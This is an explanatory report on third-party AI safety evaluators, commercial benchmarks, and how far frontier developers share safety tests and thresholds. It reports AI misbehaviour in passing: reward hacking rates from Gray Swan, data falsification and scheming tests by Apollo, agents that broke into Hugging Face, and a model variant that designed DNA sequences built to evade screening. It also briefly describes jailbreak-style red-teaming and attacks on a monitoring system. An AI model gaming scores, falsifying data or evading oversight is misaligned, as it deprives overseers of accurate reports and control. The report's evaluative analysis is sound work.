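# Third-party AI safety evaluators and the adoption of commercial benchmarks across developers

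## What third-party evaluators do and who they are

A third-party AI safety evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model but is neither its developer nor its customer. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities (helping someone make a chemical weapon, or breaking into computer networks), harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and gaps in a model's safeguards. Most of the models they test come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose systems and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies also run their own tests, but they bring in outsiders partly for knowledge they lack, such as virology, and partly because a company with a product to launch is a poor judge of that product's safety.

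Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside checks, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen third-party evaluation organisations worldwide. Many more people rely on their results. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), customers use test scores as a stand-in for qualities they can't check themselves, funders use them to decide where to direct money, and regulators, who can't observe a model's abilities directly, also rely on them.

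### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, the systems around them or the organisations that operate them. It uses "verification" more narrowly, for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

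The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because these stay the same, anyone can compare two models' results. DualChem, which the company Scale AI published in October 2026, is a typical safety benchmark. It has 600 chemistry questions with "dual-use" answers, meaning that the same knowledge could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally got about half the questions right and the best about 67 percent. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. The benchmark therefore measures both what a model knows, through its accuracy, and how well its protections work, through its willingness to answer.

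Red-teamers search for a model's failures without a fixed list of questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose member firms develop AI models, describes the usual techniques: prompts that get round a model's safety training, long conversations that gradually wear down its limits, and rewordings of requests it would refuse if a user put them plainly. Red teams can also test a company's defences. In March 2026 a staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) reported that three weeks of attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents had revealed several new vulnerabilities. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, which is hard to compare across developers and depends heavily on the team's skill. If the testers find nothing, the model may be robust, or the testers may not have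 been skilled enough.

An audit looks at the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Some questions can't be answered by testing the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of whether a developer's monitoring covers every place where the developer uses a model. Full audits were still a proposal at the end of 2025, though Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

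### How a test runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can be trusted to book a flight. The evaluator builds a mock airline website with invented flights and writes an instruction to book the cheapest direct flight from London to Rome on 3 May for one passenger. A language model on its own only produces text, so it also needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it attempts the task. The harness gives the model the instruction and the contents of the first page. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button, and the harness carries it out and returns the next page. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. A script then checks the website's database and scores the run 1 if one seat is booked on the right flight, and 0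 otherwise. Models don't behave identically every time, so the evaluator repeats the run, perhaps ten times. If seven of the ten runs succeed, the score for this item is 70 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

A score like that can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works on agent evaluation, uses flight booking as his example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A script that checks only the final booking will pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way, such as buying three wrong tickets and then cancelling them. An evaluator who cares about safety has to examine the whole record of steps and have a rule for scoring it, and two evaluators with different rules will report different results for the same run.

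The score also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. According to TIME's profile of METR, this involves finding the prompts that work best, giving the model useful tools, and training it further on the skills the task needs. Elicitation can change the score substantially. For example, if a model succeeds at a task one time in five, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts any success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. An evaluator could honestly report 20 percent or 67 percent for the same model and task, and a reader can't interpret either figure without knowing how many attempts the model had.

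Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. They interfere with tests of ability, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero whether or not it knows the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that evaluators may need a version with limited safety training to test underlying abilities, and a version with representative safeguards to test whether an attacker could get past them. Readers can interpret a result only if they know which version the evaluator had.

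Readers mostly look for such details in the system card, the report of tests and results that a developer publishes with a model, but they often don't find them. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how evaluators reached their results, and Brundage and colleagues note that some developers don't name the outside evaluators they used.

### Who the evaluators are

Evaluators differ in legal form and in what they offer. The table gives the main kinds with examples.

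| Kind | Organisation | Legal form | What it sells or gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Irregular | Private company (as of 2025) | Sells tests of models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks |
| Company | Gray Swan | Private company (as of 2025) | Sells red-teaming and protective software; runs public contests to break models |
| Company | Scale AI | Private company | Sells data and evaluation services; publishes benchmark results |
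| Company | Vals AI | Private company (as of 2025) | Ranks models on professional work such as law and finance |
| Company | Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | Tests models for scheming against their developers; offers monitoring tools |
| Nonprofit | METR | Nonprofit living on donations | Publishes evaluations and reviews; takes no fee for risk assessments |
| Nonprofit | SecureBio | Nonprofit | Tests models' abilities in biology |
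| Nonprofit | Transluce | Nonprofit | Researches model behaviour and evaluation methods |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of the UK government (as of 2025) | Tests models before release; publishes research and free testing software |
| Government institute | CAISSI | Part of the US Department of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Industry consortium | MLCommons | Nonprofit with corporate and academic members (as of 2025) | Develops shared benchmarks, including one for safety |
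| Consultancy | Accenture | Publicly traded company | Sells consulting; supplies evaluators who work inside Anthropic |

These forms can change. Apollo Research was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build monitoring products, starting with tools that watch AI coding agents. It reserved one board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, and a second seat for another independent director when the board grows. The change puts Apollo in an awkward position because the first customers it wants for its products are companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and it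 evaluates some of those companies' models.

METR, by contrast, refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the developers it studies.

The American government institute has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. In a November 2026 story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources*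 (2026), the Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that CAISSI had no permanent head, that its officials reported informally to a White House office, and that it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. CAISSI has not stopped publishing altogether, as NIST lists a paper from it on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

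A benchmark is commercial if a company owns it and sells, licenses or administers it for a fee or for business advantage. Legal form is an imperfect guide to this. Scale AI built DualChem in partnership with CAISSI and made the headline results public, but a company that sells evaluation services gains from having the government as a partner. NPR noted that Accenture also works with another arm of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in business.

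### Three jobs for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside assessments by the purpose they serve for the developer. Its members commission these assessments, so the categories describe what developers want from evaluators, but they are useful to everyone else too.

One job of third-party evaluators is to check work that the developer has already done. The most direct way is to rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring and see whether the results match. This can expose programming errors or scores that change a lot with the wording of a prompt. Rerunning the tests requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Forum concedes are often difficult to obtain. A reviewer can also assess whether the tests measure the right thing without rerunning them. For example, a quiz about pathogens might test the ability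 to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or the reviewer can examine the developer's whole argument, from test results to the decision that a model is safe enough to release. METR did this kind of work in May 2026, when it published a review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewing documents is limited because they describe what a company intended to do, which may differ from what it did.

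Evaluators also use their own methods, which the Forum classifies as "robustness". METR has its own tasks for measuring how well agents work without supervision, and Apollo has techniques for detecting covert scheming. Red-teaming is also in this category. A developer's conclusion is stronger if an outsider reaches it by a different method. If the outsider reaches a different conclusion, the developer may have missed a risk. The drawbacks are that methods vary in quality between evaluators, and that few people know both a dangerous subject and how to get a model to perform at its best.

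In the Forum's remaining category, supplementation, outside specialists add to a developer's own testing. A developer without enough biologists might hire some to design a test, or borrow staff for a busy period before a launch. This may well improve the testing, but it is hardly a check on it, because nobody outside has yet examined the result.

This matters for commercial benchmarks because either the developer or the benchmark's owner can run them. If a developer licenses a benchmark and runs it in-house, the owner has contributed expertise, but the developer has still evaluated its own model. If the owner runs it on the developer's model and decides how, the result is independent evidence. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a system card that lists only the benchmark's name and a score.

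### From ARC Evals to the pledges of 2026

In the summer of 2022 Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI, in part because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. According to TIME, she alone founded what became METR that year. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its first concern was whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to spread copies of itself across the internet, which no model of the time came close to doing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR called its early tests of unreleased models informal pilots and said it still lacked formal agreements on access. Governments took up the idea of independent testing in late 2023. President Biden said companies must share independent test results with the US government,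 29 countries declared at a summit in Britain that developers of the most powerful systems were responsible for testing them, and both the US and the UK set up institutes to do some of the testing.

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) said would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Private evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. In September the leaders of frontier companies called for a more measured pace of development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that companies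 committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with Accenture, in mid-September. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document pledging, among other things, to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that by November OpenAI had signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers analyse models while they are still in training.

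## How far developers already share outside tests

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and now also works with OpenAI. Two developers who share an evaluator don't necessarily share a test, however, because the evaluator may do a different job for each of them. And when people do describe a benchmark as adopted across developers, they can mean any of four things:

- Several developers name the same benchmark in their reports.
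- They use the same questions, in the same version.
- They run the questions in the same set-up, with the same harness, the same number of attempts and the same safeguards switched on or off.
- They let the result decide the same thing, such as whether a model needs extra protections before release.

Suppose two companies both report a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. If one left out the questions with images, they ran different versions of the test. If both used every question but only one let its model search the web, their set-ups differed. Even if the runs and scores were identical, one company might hold its model back while the other released it. A regulator who hears only that both companies "use the test" can't tell these cases apart.

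### Two counts of the benchmarks developers report

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal to the developer, and the rest (about 166) came from outside evaluators. These outside evaluators tend to appear in the cards of several developers.

This is good evidence that developers use the same small group of outside evaluators. It is weaker evidence that they share tests, since a count of evaluators doesn't show whether an evaluator gave two developers the same questions. The sample also leaves out tests that developers ran but didn't publish, and models released without a public card. The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. A count of evaluations also doesn't reflect effort, because a short quiz and several weeks of red-teaming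 may each count as one.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2 percent) were highlighted by only one developer, including 89 (38.5 percent) that appeared in a single release. Another 13 percent were highlighted by two developers, and only about 24 percent by three or more. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

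These figures probably overstate how far developers share tests, because they measure shared benchmark names. Baack and his co-authors merged different ways of scoring a benchmark under one entry unless the logic of the test had fundamentally changed, so two developers who reported the same benchmark with different scoring rules would count as sharing it.

The larger limit is that the dataset is about capability. Baack and colleagues left out system cards because they wanted to know what developers advertise. They found no benchmarks that addressed bias, harm or safety, and none that tested resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Developers usually put such results in system cards, so they may still run these tests. But the absence of these benchmarks from the dataset suggests a commercial problem. Makers of capability benchmarks can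 hope that developers will want to advertise their scores, but makers of safety benchmarks have to give developers some other reason to use them.

A benchmark's popularity is also a poor sign of its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only ones. More than 60 percent of the mentions in the dataset came after that review. Developers also didn't always agree on what a shared benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured it presented it as a programming test, while others used it as evidence of reasoning or agentic skill.

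Outsiders may be supplying a smaller share of the benchmarks developers use. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them on their own models, and about half of those 36 dated from 2025. Creating a benchmark takes a company less time than persuading a rival to adopt one.

A smaller sample suggests that developers have even fewer safety tests in common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and lists which of them developers cited in 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026. It lists MMLU, a general knowledge test, for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It lists BBQ, a public test of social bias, for two developers, OpenAI (GPT-5) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6). WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, is listed only for xAI. A different set of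 benchmarks would give a different picture, and the list shows only that developers used a test, not that they ran it the same way.

### Outside safety tests in 2026

The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the best candidate for a safety benchmark shared by the whole industry. TakeoverBench chose it for that reason for its page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks scores on dangerous capabilities. The page quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", and lists the model's score as 48 percent. The wording suggests that Anthropic had the questions and could run the test itself.

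SecureBio has also run the test on other developers' models. Over eight days in April 2026, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0 percent on the full set, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54 percent for OpenAI's next flagship when it ran without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents.

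OpenAI's two scores, 52 and 54 percent, can reasonably be compared because they come from the same evaluator. However, SecureBio also plots scores for a text-only version of the test, so readers have to check which version a figure refers to. Comparing these scores with Anthropic's 48 percent is riskier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found that developers used different variations of the virology test.

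The reports often lacked the details a reader would need to correct for this. For any one evaluation, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even counting those it met only in part. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another, so a single report can be clearer about one test than another.

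Test names can make developers appear to share fewer or more tests than they do. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section headed "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which doesn't identify who wrote the questions. Another section is headed "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An open-ended version is harder because the model can't guess from a list of options, so a score on it is of little use for comparing the model with a rival that took the original.

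Developers also keep adding tests that nobody else has. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identified three that he hadn't seen before. OpenAI built two of them, including Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Using unpublished results is a sensible way to ensure that a model hasn't already read the answers, but a rival can't run the test unless OpenAI shares them. Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, supplied the third test, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can complete on its own.

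#### Who runs the same test on rival models

Shared set-ups are easier to find where one evaluator tests every developer. In an early example reported by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that paid for several benchmarks, the British and American government institutes used the same three sources of tasks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The sources were LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking, and METR's tasks for agents. Neither developer had to adopt the tests, because the institutes brought them.

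Gray Swan, the red-teaming company, now does something similar in public. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker assesses models on 17 indicators. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google did much better on prompt injection, where Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of compromise of any model, at 2.3 percent. A developer with such mixed results could advertise only the better one, which is a good reason for someone else to publish both. Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of the conclusions.

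SecureBio does the same for refusals. Its BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers. SecureBio repeats the test because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent. A comparison between developers therefore needs to give the test date as well as the model version, and a system card soon goes out of date because it records how a model behaved at launch.

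Apollo's deception tests are further from being a common measure across developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had reported by July 2025. One developer's only tests of deception came from Apollo. Another used five tests of whether a model can get round human oversight without being noticed, and seven of how well it reasons about its own situation. All of these tests bear on whether a model might scheme against its developer, but a score on one set can't be converted into a score on the other. In 2026 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models are OpenAI's, so the result doesn't compare developers.

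The cyber-security company Irregular made the same kind of comparison in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, using its own benchmark, FrontierCyber. Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 85 percent of the time. The two models did about equally well at evading detection, with 52 and 51 percent.

| Test | Developer and model | Version or set-up | Run by | Result | Reported by |
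|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | All 322 questions, with images; filters off | SecureBio | 52.0% correct | SecureBio |
| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | Without the Codex harness; filters off | SecureBio | About 54% correct | SecureBio |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full set, with images | SecureBio | Better than every human expert | SecureBio |
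| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | Questions shared through the Frontier Model Forum | Apparently Anthropic | 48% correct | TakeoverBench |
| BioTIER | Models from ten developers | 542 prompts, repeated in October and November 2026 | SecureBio | One Anthropic model rose from 37% to 57% of harmless prompts answered | SecureBio |
| Reward hacking | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra; Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5; Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan's scenarios, 25 for Astra | Gray Swan | 0.8%, 4.1% and 62.8% of cases | UA.News |
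| Prompt injection | Google: Gemini 4 Argon; Nvidia: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 for Nemotron | Gray Swan | 2.3% and 94.3% compromised | UA.News |
| Deception | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's tests, including data falsification | Apollo Research | Much less falsification by Astra | Futurum Group |
| FrontierCyber | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Irregular | 100% and 85% success | Irregular |

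A developer missing from a row may still have taken the test, since developers and evaluators don't publish everything. The clearest comparisons between rivals come from Gray Swan and SecureBio, which ran their own tests and published the results themselves, without needing the developers to agree on a benchmark. But outside evaluators usually have to test a released model with its safeguards on, which suits tests of refusals or prompt injection better than tests of knowledge.

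In their own reports, developers mostly compare a model with its predecessors. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons are useful to a company's existing customers but don't help anyone choose between companies.

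A developer can also choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's 217-page safety report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A fixed outside benchmark with published scores for every rival would make this harder.

### What a result decides

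Even if developers all used the same benchmark, version and set-up, so that their scores were comparable, they could still act on those scores very differently. Each company writes its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add protections or stop, in a document usually called a safety framework.

Developers word their risk thresholds differently, and the differences matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood that spring, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to create or obtain a biological or chemical weapon and to deploy it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety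 Framework of February 2025 set one at a model that could substantially increase the ability of an actor with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, including correcting failed steps, but gives bad advice on how to spread it. The model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, because the definition covers only creating the threat. It arguably hasn't crossed Anthropic's, because the graduate still can't deploy the weapon. Whether it has crossed Google's depends on how much closer the graduate has come to causing mass casualties, which the test didn't measure. All three companies could accept the evaluator's result, but only OpenAI would clearly have to add protections.

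In practice, the companies would probably be more cautious than this. A company that isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the protections anyway, and a careful one would. But the company has to make that choice itself, because none of the three definitions contains a test score. Someone at each company has to argue from "52 percent on virology questions" to "meaningful help for a novice", and two honest people could easily disagree about whether the argument works.

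A framework could be much more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted the frameworks to include if-then rules. Under such a rule, if a measurable indicator of danger reaches a stated level, the company's protections must reach a stated strength, and the company pauses if it can't manage that. A shared benchmark would fit this kind of rule because two companies could write the same test and score into their frameworks.

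The 12 companies' frameworks had a median score of 18 percent, and Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let standards slip across the industry. The scores cover written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework.

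#### Threshold decisions in 2026

Companies' verdicts on their own models are hard to compare, as decisions from 2026 show. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical", its top level, for cyber-security, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of its thresholds, according to its summary for the model.

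Anthropic's CB-2 is a much higher bar than OpenAI's High, because CB-2 is about novel weapons and High, at least as OpenAI defined it in 2025, is about help with known threats. A single model could reach High at OpenAI and fall short of CB-2 at Anthropic. A newspaper report that one company was over the line, one under it and one unsure could therefore mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI's model was the most dangerous in biology.

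The evidence behind Anthropic's decision was also of a kind that no multiple-choice benchmark supplies. Teams of experts worked with the model on demanding scientific problems, and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have changed it. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to outside tests, because any score is compatible with any decision if a company hasn't said in advance which score would matter.

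The companies also disagree over automated AI research, which raises the worry that models will speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, its first release at that level. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its own threshold for automated research. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

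Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic could not be confident in its conclusion given METR's estimate. He acknowledged that the estimate concerned a newer internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an older one, but he considered the two reasonably close in capability. Anthropic and Mowshowitz therefore disagreed about what the outside evaluator's estimate implied, even though it bore directly on a threshold.

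Some decisions don't rely on any outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk assessment by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This shortcut is reasonable if the earlier judgement was sound, but a company that uses it can go through several releases without needing a benchmark that its rivals also use.

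An outside result can still lead a developer to change a model when no threshold is involved. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and ran a test that asks a model to design DNA sequences that would get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused, although earlier pre-release models had refused more often. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it told OpenAI, which then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

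## Building a safety benchmark for more than one developer

A benchmark owner who wants several developers to rely on the same test has to make choices that any of them could dispute. The owner decides which harm to test for, who writes the questions, which answers are correct, how to compare models with people, and how to turn answers into a score. The owner also has to check that the score is related to the harm, and plan for when models answer nearly every question correctly.

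Benchmark owners can make these choices very differently. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures a model's knowledge, while AILuminate, from the MLCommons consortium, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful reply when a user tries to get one.

### Stating the harm and the claim

Suppose the harm is that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. No benchmark can measure that directly, so the owner has to choose a narrower claim for the score to support. It could be any of these, from the easiest to support to the hardest:

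- The model answers practical questions about virology correctly.
- It would give the same answers to someone with bad intentions.
- A novice with the model would get further in a laboratory than a novice without it.
- Releasing the model makes an attack more likely.

The Virology Capabilities Test supports only the first claim. Reflection, a developer that ran the test on its own model and 12 others, acknowledges this in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test doesn't assess whether a model is willing to help, whether anyone could carry out the work, or how much the model would improve a user's results. Its questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material. This probably makes developers more comfortable handling the test, but it also makes the test a less direct measure of the harm that worries people.

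Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. It depends as much on the claim being made from the score as on the questions. The same 52 percent score can be good evidence that a model knows virology but poor evidence that it would help a terrorist.

AILuminate makes a broader but shallower claim. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers general-purpose chatbots, in text, with one prompt and one reply. It has 12 hazard categories:

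- Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Two depend on the context: sexual content and specialised advice (financial, medical, legal or electoral).

A company can leave out the last two where they don't matter, since sexual content might be unacceptable in a children's app but the main purpose of another product. Nearly every developer of a consumer chatbot has to worry about the other ten, so the list is a good basis for a shared test.

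### Writing the tasks and fixing the answers

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in SecureBio's test. Each question presents four to ten statements about a laboratory method or an experiment that went wrong, and the model has to select all the correct ones. The July 2026 release, VCT-V2, has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. The test is small, but each question needs one specialist to write it and another to check it.

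MLCommons needed far more prompts and less expertise for each one, so it hired companies to write them. It heard from more than 25 candidates, asked six for full proposals and chose three, which contributed roughly equal numbers of prompts. The three companies wrote 24,000 prompts in total. Half are for developers to practise on, and MLCommons keeps the rest confidential for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a naive user who simply asks for something harmful, while others imitate a user who knows a little about how chatbots refuse and might claim to be an AI safety researcher.

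Under its contracts, MLCommons owns all the prompts, and suppliers had to write new ones. These terms matter because a developer that could buy the same prompts from a supplier could train on them and get a better score than its rivals.

The benchmark's owner then has to decide which answers count as correct. For a virology question, the owner lists the correct statements. A chatbot can refuse a request in thousands of ways, so for AILuminate, MLCommons instead wrote rules about which replies count as violations. For example, a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot itself may not.

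Some of these rules make grading consistent but less valid. Specialised advice passes if the chatbot adds a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A chatbot could therefore give bad medical advice, tell the user to consult a doctor, and pass. A hospital that saw a good grade for specialised advice might easily assume the advice was good.

A more basic problem is that answer keys can be wrong, as FutureHouse's review of Humanity's Last Exam showed. Evaluators can guard against this by having experts who didn't write a question answer it without seeing the key, then investigating every disagreement. This is expensive, but rival developers will look for these errors anyway once a bad score can embarrass them.

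### Measuring human performance

Experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 text-only questions in VCT-V2, which provides a baseline for judging the models' scores. Reflection tested models on only these questions, and its results from November 2026 are the latest for this version. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 percent, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5 percent. Reflection's own model, Beam, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 percent. All 13 models in the comparison are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

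The earlier scores of 48 to 54 percent for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came from the larger 322-question set or from versions that developers ran themselves. The scores don't establish that open models have caught up with the best commercial ones in virology, because the open models were tested on a later version and were given no questions with images.

The low expert score also needs explaining. The questions may be so specialised that even a virologist knows only some of the answers, the scoring may be harsh, or the answer key may contain errors. Readers can't tell which explanation is right unless the owner publishes how many experts took the test, which questions each one saw, how long they had, and whether they could look things up. SecureBio has addressed specialisation in some of its other tests by giving experts questions from their own fields. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities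 Test, a score of 31 percent is above the median for such experts.

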